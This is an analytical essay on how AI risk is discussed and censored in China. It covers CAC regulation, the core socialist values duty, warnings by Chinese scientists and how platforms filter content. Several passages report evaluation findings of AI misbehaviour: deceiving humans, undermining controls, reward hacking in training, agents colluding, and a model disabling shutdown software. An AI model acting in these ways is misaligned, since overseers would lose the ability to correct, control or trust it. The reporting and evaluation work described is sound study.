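# Public Warnings about AI Risk in China: Political Limits, the Influence of Critics, and China's Role in International Standards

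## How AI risk and public speech are governed in China

China is one of the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence, and the Chinese Communist Party regulates both the technology and what people may say about it in public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) does much of both. It polices online content, and companies must satisfy it before they launch an AI model to the public. Scientists who warn the public about AI therefore speak through media that the AI regulator also supervises.

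Warning about AI risk is not in itself taboo in China, and the president does it himself. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI must always stay under human control. In September 2025, two bodies under the CAC published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a guidance document that covers loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that its remedies include "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

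Chinese readers also follow the Western debate. For *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026) collected 61 mainland articles and posts about four Western essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years. Most of the coverage treated the essays seriously and sympathetically, and 85% of the sources took no position on the arguments they reported. Duff estimates a likely readership of over a million for the two most popular essays. All four originals appear freely accessible from mainland China.

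Yet almost nobody in China presses the point independently of the state. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, finds no independent network of digital rights groups, unions, parents' organisations, investigative journalists and public-interest lawyers that could challenge the government and the technology companies over AI. Experts advise and users complain online, within limits the state sets. Wang attributes this silence to "control, not consent", which is plausible but hard to prove because willing and unwilling silence look alike when the media is controlled.

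### Who controls public speech

The Party's propaganda system reaches from the Central Propaganda Department in Beijing down to provincial and local offices. *Engineers of the Human Soul* (2023) describes this structure level by level. Newspapers and broadcasters answer to this system, and its officials tell editors which subjects to promote, play down or avoid.

The CAC is the main authority online. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, it became responsible for all online content in August 2014 but at first struggled to rein in better-resourced rivals, including the Propaganda Department. Accounts of its exact position differ. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, places it directly under the Propaganda Department. Lingua Sinica, a reference site on the same subject, calls it the executive arm of a Party commission that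 Xi chairs, and says the CAC's head is also a deputy head of the Propaganda Department. The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) supports this second description. It describes the CAC as "one body with two nameplates", both a state institution and a Party body that answers to the Central Committee. Its Party status gives it more political weight than an ordinary ministry.

Rules that the CAC issued in 2017 also require a permit for any website, app or social media account that publishes reports or commentary on politics, the economy, diplomacy or other public affairs, and they bar private investors from running original news-gathering. The permit requirement probably covers an account that comments on the government's AI policy, but not a popular account that explains how a new model works.

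The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, makes platforms responsible for managing what their users post. Once a platform discovers prohibited content, it must stop the content from spreading, delete it, keep a record and report to the authorities. Regulators can fine a platform that fails to do this, suspend its service or revoke its licence. Because platforms can be penalised over their users' posts and "harmful" is a loose term, they have good reason to delete more than the law requires. The CAC also oversees an investment fund that takes "golden shares", small stakes that give the state special control rights, in some major digital firms.

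So many people are answerable for a text that it is often impossible to say who cut it. *AI 2027*, one of the four essays in Duff's sample, describes a race between the United States and China, but one Chinese article about it left the race out. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* could not determine whether this was due to a cautious author, an editor, a publisher's guidelines or an order from above. Duff found similar omissions on a larger scale. Only 43% of the sources mentioned US-China competition, a central theme of all four essays. One financial news provider ran a near-complete translation of an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the US company Anthropic, but omitted the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party as a threat. Duff thinks individual contributors or editors made most of these cuts, because the originals remain available and some Chinese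 sources do discuss the China passages. That would be self-censorship, which means leaving something out in advance, without an order, to avoid trouble. The inference is reasonable, although the evidence would look the same if someone had privately told an editor to make the cuts.

### The "core socialist values" duty

The state has placed a specific duty on those who provide or use chatbots and other systems that produce text, images or video. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), issued by the CAC and six other central government bodies, took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", twelve official values that the Party adopted in 2012, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The article also bans specific kinds of content, including content that incites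 subversion, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability, and "fake and harmful information". Its other clauses cover discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and accuracy, which are familiar concerns for regulators in many countries.

Three further provisions give the duty force:

- Article 9 treats the provider as the producer of whatever the model generates. This is stricter than the rule for platforms, which only host what other people write.
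- Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal output to stop it, remove it, retrain or adjust the model, and report to the authorities.
- Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".

Article 2, however, exempts companies and institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public. The measures therefore govern the output Chinese users receive from models, but they don't cover a dangerous system that stays in the laboratory, where some of the scenarios that most worry researchers would begin. General rules on media and platforms, rather than these measures, govern what a scientist writes about AI in an article.

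A technical standard of March 2025 sets out how to test for compliance with the duty. According to Colville's China Media Project analysis, developers must guard against 31 risks, with violations of core socialist values at the top, and must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. One set of sample questions, which a body involved in drafting the standard helped to write, presents advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville asked three approved Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two returned a stock statement about the government's protection of ethnic cultures. The third, from Alibaba, named some programmes and included praise for official initiatives.

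### What *anquan* means

The standard presents all this as AI safety, which is a reasonable use of the Chinese term. The word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", the prevention of accidents, and "security", protection against threats, including political ones. "AI safety" in a Chinese document may therefore refer to the technical reliability of a system, control over its content, or the security of the regime. Official translations do not resolve the ambiguity. The English version of Xi's 2026 speech translates the word as "security", "secure" and "safety and security".

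In July 2024, the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets the direction of economic and social policy for about five years. Its decision included the clause 建立人工智能安全监管制度, which the official English version translates as "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Bloomberg (2024) reported a plan for an "AI security supervision system", using "security" for 安全 where the official version has "safety".

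If *anquan* here means technical reliability, the clause means that inspectors will check whether a model fails, deceives its users or resists shutdown. If it means content control, the clause continues what the CAC was already doing, since its earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required "safety/security evaluations" aimed largely at politically sensitive material. If it means regime security, the clause requires the state to stop hostile forces from turning AI against the Party. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, used the word in this last sense in September 2026, in a magazine that the CAC publishes. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) quotes him describing AI-made rumours as a direct threat to "political, institutional and ideological security".

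Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, notes that the plenum clause appears in a subsection on public security, after food and drug safety, biosafety and cybersecurity, while a separate section deals with AI-generated content. Sheehan therefore concludes that the leadership had large-scale threats to public safety in mind, not content. The kind of threat is less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, whereas a follow-up article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models.

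Other texts address several concerns at once. According to China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that Framework 2.0 protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Colville fears that Western researchers notice only the last of these and assume an agreement that does not exist. Sheehan sees real movement towards international concerns about catastrophic risk. Both can be right, because political control and catastrophic risk tend to appear in different kinds of document. As Sheehan and Singer note, control of politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules, while Framework 2.0, which discusses weapons and human control, is not binding. The newsletter AI Safety in China likewise found that the country's first national standards on AI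 security covered current harms but not emerging frontier risks.

### Four kinds of concern

People who worry about AI in China worry about different things, and the state gives them very different amounts of room.

Loss of control is the concern that Xi and Framework 2.0 have raised. It is an officially endorsed topic, but little binding regulation addresses it so far.

Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, for example to build weapons, break into computer networks or spread disinformation. Much of Chen's essay is about misuse by foreigners and "hostile forces". Framework 2.0 warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Despite the wording, this is a warning about misuse, because it describes terrorists obtaining that knowledge.

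Social harm covers lost jobs, fraud, and damage to children or to users who grow dependent on a chatbot. Chinese media discuss these matters fairly openly, especially when writers present them as part of responsible governance. Wang cites a widely discussed court ruling that a company could not lawfully dismiss a worker on the grounds that AI had taken over the job. But Sheehan observes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that the Party now worries about both unemployment and public anxiety over it.

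State surveillance is the government's own use of AI to watch people, such as through facial recognition or predictive policing. It is the least open of the four to public discussion. Chen's six risks include neither state surveillance nor loss of control. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warned that big data surveillance and a planned national cyber identity system would expand state power over citizens, the authorities deleted the posts and suspended Lao's account.

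The difference seems to be who would be blamed. People who warn about loss of control blame a machine, and those who warn about misuse usually blame a criminal or a foreign enemy. Those who warn about social harm can blame an employer or a company, although the state may also be blamed if it subsidised the technology. Critics of surveillance have to blame the state directly.

### Concern and dissent

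Technical dissent is a specialist's public disagreement, based on their expertise, with an official policy or state-backed project. Expressing concern about AI is not in itself dissent. Wen Gao, who directs a major AI laboratory and once lectured the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, on AI, co-wrote a 2021 paper arguing that a self-improving AI would lead to catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. The warning opposed no policy, and the leadership has since adopted similar language. A specialist would be dissenting if they argued in public that a particular state laboratory should stop training its next model because nobody could control the result.

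Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026) report in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that some influential members of China's AI policy community have expressed interest, in private conversation, in slowing frontier development, meaning work on the most capable general-purpose models. The Foreign Ministry had dismissed Amodei's September 2026 essay in favour of a slowdown as "fearmongering". Publishing this view might therefore count as dissent, although the official attacks were mostly about how the essay treated China and barely addressed the idea of slowing down. How far someone can publicly support a slowdown is uncertain, probably for Chinese experts as well.

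Most people who speak about AI risk with any authority are within-system experts, meaning specialists who work for or advise a state university, academy, ministry or Party body and whose standing depends on it. Independent writers and activists, Chinese specialists who have settled abroad, and company staff with no advisory role are outside the system. The boundary is sometimes unclear. Alibaba and Huawei both appear in the acknowledgements of Framework 2.0, and an engineer who helps draft such a document is advising the state while the work lasts. Experts inside the system can also dissent. In 2019, Lao Dongyan, who teaches at a state university, publicly criticised the use of facial recognition in Beijing's subway.

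## Who in China has warned about AI, and what they said

At least a dozen prominent people in China, most of them senior scientists at state institutions, have publicly warned that advanced AI could do grave harm or escape human control. Outsiders took some time to notice them. Sheehan (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, notes that for most of the previous five years it was unclear whether Chinese scientists shared some leading Western scientists' fears of extreme risk.

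Much of the record comes from two compilations. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. It collects statements that suggest China is willing to coordinate, and leaves out people who disagree. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* is a blog post about Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, whom the blogger chose partly because they are among the most vocal on safety. Both are useful for what individuals said but can't show how common such views are among Chinese researchers.

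The table covers seven of the best-known speakers. WAIC is the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which draws both Chinese and foreign guests.

| Speaker | Post | Main forums | Audience | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi Zeng | Director of an AI ethics and governance centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | UN Security Council, open letters, panel with a US senator | Mostly foreign | A pause on the largest models (2023); global priority for extinction risk |
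| Andrew Yao | Professor at Tsinghua University; China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computing | Scientists' dialogues, WAIC, press interviews | Chinese and foreign | Stronger safety governance; "red lines" for AI behaviour |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance; adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet | Scientists' dialogues, WAIC, panel with a US senator | Chinese and foreign | "Red lines"; more effective international agreements |
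| Ya-Qin Zhang | Dean of Tsinghua's institute for AI industry research; former president of Baidu | 2023 extinction statement | Mostly foreign | Global priority for extinction risk |
| Huang Tiejun | Professor at Peking University; chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI | Chinese articles and interviews, 2023 pause letter | Mostly Chinese | A pause (2023); later, faster work on defences |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | WAIC, talks in China | Mostly Chinese | Safety research that keeps pace with capability |
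| Zhang Bo | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence | Wuzhen internet conference, talks in China | Mostly Chinese | Testing and supervision; restrictions on machines smarter than people |

### Open letters and foreign platforms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yi Zeng and Huang Tiejun signed it. Two months later the US-based Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang signed it. Chinese scientists also signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree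 that developers can do it safely.

Signatures like these are weak evidence of what the signatories would say in China. Foreign organisations wrote all three texts, in English. The pause proposed in 2023 would also have mainly affected OpenAI and its American rivals, since no Chinese laboratory had yet matched GPT-4.

Zeng has said much the same in person. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. On the long-term risk, he argued that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that finding such reasons might take decades. In a March 2024 interview he compared how a superintelligence would see people to how people see ants.

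Zeng's warning was stronger than those of China's diplomats but consistent with them. According to MIRI, the Chinese ambassador Zhang Jun warned at the same Security Council meeting that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and said people must be able to stop it at critical moments. The *Global Times*, a newspaper under the Party's *People's Daily*, published Zeng's remarks the next day.

In April 2026 Zeng and Xue Lan joined an online panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders on the "existential threat" of AI. Zeng said that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Xue said that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be.

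Andrew Yao speaks to both audiences. In June 2025 he warned of "existential risks" and predicted that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people". A month later he gave an interview to a Chinese business outlet at WAIC. According to Yicai's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Yao said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, was arriving faster than expected and that safety governance had to become stronger. He explained that designers of traditional algorithms can often prove how their algorithms will behave, but today's AI has no such theoretical guarantee. This point carries more weight than a general remark about the future because it concerns Yao's own field, the theory of computation.

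### The Shanghai statement of July 2025

The most specific joint text came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that leading computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada have run since 2023. The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai on July 22–25, 2025, just before WAIC. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, describes the result. The participants signed a "Shanghai Consensus" that cites "increasing evidence suggesting that advanced future AI systems may deceive humans" and escape control. It has three demands:

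- Developers of frontier AI should give assurances that their systems are safe.
- Countries should commit to global red lines for AI behaviour, in a form that others can verify.
- Governments and funders should invest in systems that are safe by design.

The Chinese signatories included Yao, Xue, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI's chief executive Brian Tse, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the start-up StepFun. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' controls, whereas earlier statements in the series had described the risks as mostly in the future.

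They were therefore willing to say in Shanghai, alongside foreigners, that current systems were a problem. But none of the demands is aimed specifically at China, and the second would bind the United States just as much.

Other experts spoke at WAIC itself that week. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, said that AI that directs its own training could develop beyond people's ability to predict or control it. He had not spoken publicly about frontier risks before. Yu Xiaohui heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that tests AI models and advises on policy. Yu warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials.

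Not all experts in the state system rank these dangers highly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that an expert at a leading national security think tank warned of people losing control over AI. But *AI Safety in China #24* covers a safety report from a major state-affiliated think tank that treats loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, on the grounds that it is unlikely in the near term.

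### Warnings in Chinese

Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo have made most of their statements in Chinese, and these show more of their reasoning than a signature can.

Huang has written about the subject the longest. In 2015 he argued that nothing fundamental prevents people from building a machine that equals or surpasses the human brain. He hoped that such a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than humanity, but conceded that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". In 2021 he and six co-authors sorted the dangers of artificial general intelligence into three categories: models nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an uncontrollable "consciousness". The blogger behind Logogram finds the paper confused in places. It uses "consciousness" both for something researchers should develop and for the quality that makes a machine evade control.

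Huang's support for a pause seems to have faded. In a mid-2025 interview he said that people should not blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp, but should build stronger shields. He has also called for as much investment in dealing with risks as in development, though he doubted this was realistic. The Beijing Academy of AI, which he chairs, has not been a major producer of safety research.

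Zhou began speaking about safety more recently, but his institution does much more of the safety work. His main idea is the "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, as on a 45-degree line. At WAIC in 2025 he proposed five levels of AI with matching safety standards. At the fourth level, a system can outperform 99% of human experts in many fields and should be able to reflect on its own behaviour. His laboratory and Concordia AI also published a risk framework with red lines for deception, self-replication, cyberattacks and other dangers. Zhou now chairs a new working group on AI safety standards, and in March 2026 he asked it to anticipate frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

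The laboratory's published work so far falls short of Zhou's plans. One of its main projects, SafeWork-R1, is meant to demonstrate a model with safety built in from the start, but Logogram found no fundamental difference from the way other companies train their models.

Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, has been more worried about existing systems. At the Wuzhen internet conference in 2022, he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only once the machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that neural networks are hard to explain and easy to fool. He has asked for rigorous testing, supervision throughout development and use, and legal limits on deliberate misuse. He also says that people will lose control of machines if they surpass human intelligence, so such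 machines need to be restricted and regulated. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

### Are the warnings meant for foreigners?

Some Americans doubt that China has a real debate about AI risk. Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a US defence think tank, told Congress in June 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC". If he is right, Chinese experts who sign international statements may be telling foreigners what they want to hear, perhaps to encourage the United States to slow its AI development.

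Most of the material that Logogram cites appeared on Chinese platforms, much of it in speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted it in English. This counts against the idea that the warnings were meant to mislead foreigners. The scientists are also among the most authoritative voices on AI that Chinese people with a moderate interest in the subject are likely to hear.

This argument fits Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo well. It fits Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang less well, because their best-known warnings were in English or for international bodies. The wording also tends to vary with the audience. The plainest talk of extinction and the calls for a pause appear mostly on foreign platforms and in foreign-written letters, while the talks in China are mainly about testing, supervision and investment in safety. The difference is one of degree, since Zhang Bo has also warned of "catastrophic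 consequences" if AI develops a consciousness of its own.

Logogram suggests that some experts may have another motive, which is to be seen as part of a global class of farsighted thinkers. That seems more likely for people who took up the subject recently and have said little of substance. It does not fit Huang, who was writing about machine intelligence seven years before ChatGPT.

### Voices from companies

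People who work for China's AI companies say much less in public. The two best-known warnings from DeepSeek, the Hangzhou start-up whose low-cost model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, are narrower than the headlines suggest.

In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, appeared with the chief executives of five other technology companies at the government-organised World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. According to RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025), a Reuters report on the Hong Kong broadcaster's site, Chen said that AI could threaten jobs within five to ten years and take over the rest of human work within ten to twenty. He said technology companies would then have to act as "defender". He described himself as "extremely positive about the technology" but negative about its effect on society. According to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese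 technology newspaper, he also wanted companies to say openly which professions were likely to disappear.

Chen was warning about social harm, and nothing in these reports concerns machines escaping control. His choice of subject was still fairly bold. He had been asked about DeepSeek's success and its open-source approach, and *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* (Thorbecke, 2025) describes the subject he raised as one that Beijing has spent years trying to bury.

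The second example is a technical paper from September 2026. Its last listed author, after more than a hundred others, is Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that runs sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, for AI agents to practise tasks in during training. A single unit of about 160 machines runs about three million sandboxes a day. The paper lists seven properties that the platform has to cope with, including "Agent execution is untrustworthy". It explains that agents may corrupt files, use up resources or interfere with other parts of the system, so engineers have to restrict their access.

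Journalists made Liang's paper sound more like a public warning than it is. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, says it "bluntly warns" that agents can be untrustworthy, and DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026) led with the founder's name. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) candidly reports that agents attempt it frequently. But in computer security, "untrusted" describes any program the system has to contain, whether or not engineers expect it to do damage. The paper is good evidence that DeepSeek knows its agents misbehave, but it contains no requests to the public or the government.

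Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that worry American companies. He said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks too, though he acknowledged the need for balance.

Companies also publish few safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study in which the US research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. The researchers could match published safety results to only 31 of these models, and only nine had results published by launch. The companies may have tested more models in private. Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that DeepSeek reportedly does this.

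### What the speakers have in common

The seven scientists in the table all hold senior posts at state universities, the state academy or state-backed laboratories, which makes them within-system experts. Several also have formal roles close to government. Yao, Xue and Zeng help lead CnAISDA, the network that represents China abroad on AI safety. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the network's leaders as influential experts who already had strong government and international connections. No junior researcher or independent activist has a comparable public profile as a critic of AI.

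Many more people in China work on AI safety than speak publicly about it. Concordia AI's July 2026 report, *State of AI Safety in China*, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) adds that the report identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and that the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten. Research activity is growing, but these numbers do not measure how many of the researchers are worried, because someone can write a paper on making models more reliable without believing that AI threatens humanity.

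In their public warnings, the seven speak of "AI", "large models" or "superintelligence" and do not single out a Chinese laboratory or policy as dangerous. Huang did comment on a particular company's product, but it was an American one, OpenAI's GPT-5. He claimed that the 2023 pause letter had delayed it, which is implausible because OpenAI released several other major models in the meantime.

Technical reports are more direct. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of 18 leading models, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark notes in his newsletter Import AI (2025) that collusion between AI agents appeared most in a DeepSeek model. A state-backed laboratory had published an unflattering result about a company that Beijing treats as a national symbol. Reports differ, however, in whether they name the models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* shows that CAICT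 found high risks in Chinese models but mostly left their names out of its results, while researchers at Peking University named a DeepSeek model in which they found a flaw.

Public criticism of named Chinese AI models has become more common in 2026. In October, a Chinese AI safety group said that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). In November, Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside evaluation that DeepSeek had commissioned. According to the report, DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and the two sides had agreed on the fee in advance. These cases show that it is possible to criticize a named Chinese model, at least by publishing test results,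 and sometimes with the company's cooperation.

Calls for a halt are rarer. Zeng and Huang signed a letter calling for one in 2023, but it mainly concerned American companies. In 2026, experts told Sheehan and Zhuang privately that they were interested in a slowdown. In his speech at WAIC, Zheng came close to questioning the pace of AI in China. Speaking about companies and countries in general, he warned that faster deployment might bring them a temporary strategic advantage but would probably weaken human oversight. A month later, the State Council published its "AI+" plan. Lee reports that the plan aims to raise adoption of AI agents and new smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

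The most concrete Chinese proposal for stopping AI development came from a senior legal scholar who, according to Concordia AI, wants the central government to have the power to pause AI that poses existential risks. Officials would decide whether to use this new power.

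## Which AI criticism gets published and which gets removed

Chinese readers can find plenty of writing about what AI might do to jobs, and a fair amount about whether it might escape human control. They can find very little that criticises the state's own use of AI or its restrictions on foreign chatbots. Authors or editors probably cut most of this criticism before publication, although nobody has measured this directly.

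### The path of a text

Suppose an engineer in Shanghai writes an article about AI for a WeChat public account, a kind of blog inside China's main messaging app. Parts of the article can be removed at several stages, and the engineer often won't learn who removed them or why.

The engineer who writes a criticism of AI is the first to censor it. The rules ban broad categories such as "spreading rumours" and "endangering national security", so the engineer has to guess where the limits are. Erratic enforcement makes this hard. HRIC (2026), the monthly digest of the group Human Rights in China, describes how a Tencent platform apparently blocked a Communist Youth League video celebrating the Party's 105th anniversary.

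At a professional outlet, an editor checks the text next. Party guidelines can require editors to add material as well as cut it. CECC's *Freedom of Expression* (2024), a report by a US congressional commission on China, describes how editors at Sixth Tone, an English-language outlet known for covering sensitive social issues, had to follow Party guidelines more strictly under new management and publish "at least one positive story a week". A personal account has no editor, so the engineer's text would go straight to the platform.

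Batke and Edelson's *II. Service-Level Censorship* describes how platforms use software to compare each post with lists of keywords and either block it or pass it to a person. Some words are sensitive only in combination. One reviewer told an interviewer that "concentration camp" becomes sensitive next to "Xinjiang". By the same logic, an article about facial recognition could pass, while one about facial recognition in Xinjiang would not. The software also checks images, and by 2021 Baidu and Tencent were looking for homophones, which users had long substituted for banned words.

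Human reviewers take the unclear cases. Law (2026), in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, describes the same division of labour and argues that the software still needs human help because users keep inventing coded language. The worker whom Batke and Edelson cite says frontline staff at a major search engine inspect more than 10,000 items a day. Over a ten-hour day, that leaves less than four seconds per item, so reviewers have no time to weigh an argument about AI policy and are likely to react to names and phrases instead.

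A platform can still delete the article after publication. It can also hide a post from everyone except its author, as the microblogging site Weibo was doing by 2012. Law recounts how a WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality in September 2025. The message stayed visible on the sender's computer but vanished from their phone and never reached the colleague.

Penalties can then extend to the whole account. Some are mild, such as the temporary limit Index on Censorship describes, which stopped Zhang Xuefeng, a popular career adviser, from gaining new followers. Others are permanent, and Lingua Sinica lists feminist and LGBTQ accounts that disappeared from WeChat around International Women's Day in March 2026. Closing an account takes away a writer's audience and past work, so the threat of closure probably deters people more than the threat of losing one article.

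Officials can intervene at any of these points by sending instructions to editors and platforms. In 2017, Cook reported in *China Media Bulletin* that the US organisation Freedom House had analysed over 500 leaked directives, and that the vast majority demanded "negative" actions, such as deleting an article. HRIC also notes that 718 directives the video platform LeTV received between 2017 and 2020 were leaked and published. Both collections end before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they can't show what officials now tell editors about chatbots or superintelligence. Cook also warned in 2017 that leaks were becoming rarer.

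Usually, though, companies receive no specific instructions and have to write their own blocklists. Batke and Edelson think this suits the government, because a company with an official list could excuse any failure by saying it had followed the list. The CAC also checks the platforms. In 2020 it hired an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to build a system that tests how commercial platforms respond to illicit material by posting it on them.

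Platforms also earn money from lively content, which gives them a reason to leave it up. Blake Miller, a social scientist who examined censored posts and Weibo's internal chat logs, found that platforms sometimes disobeyed directives for commercial reasons. The engineer's article might therefore stay up on one platform and be removed from another.

### Where most is lost

Deletion after publication is the easiest step to observe, because anyone can save an article and check later whether the link still works. China Digital Times, a California-based site, keeps an archive of articles that have disappeared. Its tally for November 2026, *【404文库】中国数字时代2026年11月404文章统计* (2026), records 39 deleted articles and a running total of 2,785. AI is not among the main topics it lists, which include a man sentenced to prison after demanding unpaid wages and the suicide of an associate professor.

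Censors may still be deleting articles about AI. *Deleted articles added to China Digital Times' 404 archive in September 2026* (2026), a summary on the site anoni.net, stresses that the archive holds only a small fraction of what disappears each day. According to the Chinese version, 29 of September's 31 articles came from WeChat and none from Weibo, partly because of how the archive collects material. A dead link also does not show who removed an article. The archive's editors believe that censorship explains the great majority of cases, but that a few authors withdrew their own work under pressure.

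Authors often can't supply the missing information, since they may not have it either. The anoni.net writers searched the main content rules, in force since March 2020, and found no clause that requires a platform to notify the author or hear an objection. The CAC's draft revision of a separate set of rules, released for comment in July 2026, would require platforms to handle user appeals.

In an experiment published in *Science* in 2014, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts measured what platforms block before publication. They opened accounts on 100 Chinese social media sites and submitted 1,200 posts. Automated systems held back about 40% of the posts for review, and 63% of those never appeared, so about a quarter of all submissions were blocked. An earlier study by the same researchers found that censors had deleted about 13% of posts that were already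 online. The two samples differ, because the experiment used deliberately contentious subjects, but the figures suggest that filtering before publication matters at least as much as later deletion.

Neither study could count the posts that people decided not to write. Law offers some indirect evidence that there are many. People in a repressive state write so little forbidden material that censorship software has few examples to learn from, which scholars call the "authoritarian data problem." Self-censorship therefore probably suppresses more criticism than any later step does, but this evidence doesn't show how much.

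### How four Western essays changed in Chinese

A foreign text offers a way to observe these early cuts, because a researcher can compare the Chinese version with the original. Duff did this for coverage of four essays:

- *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues for a US government project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb.
- *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence.
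- *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a race between the United States and China.
- *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, sets out the main risks of powerful AI and possible defences.

The last two were each covered in over 20 of the 61 Chinese sources, compared with 13 for Aschenbrenner's essay and six for *Superintelligence Strategy*. The last two likely had over a million readers each, and Duff puts the readership of the other two in the hundreds of thousands. Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, discussions of Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000 views.

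The neutral framing that Duff found in 85% of the sources may partly reflect caution, since a summary lets the author attribute an alarming idea to a foreigner. Some readers went further, including a Zhihu user who wrote that "we are now seconds before this car goes out of control" and that the people in the back were still discussing where to eat.

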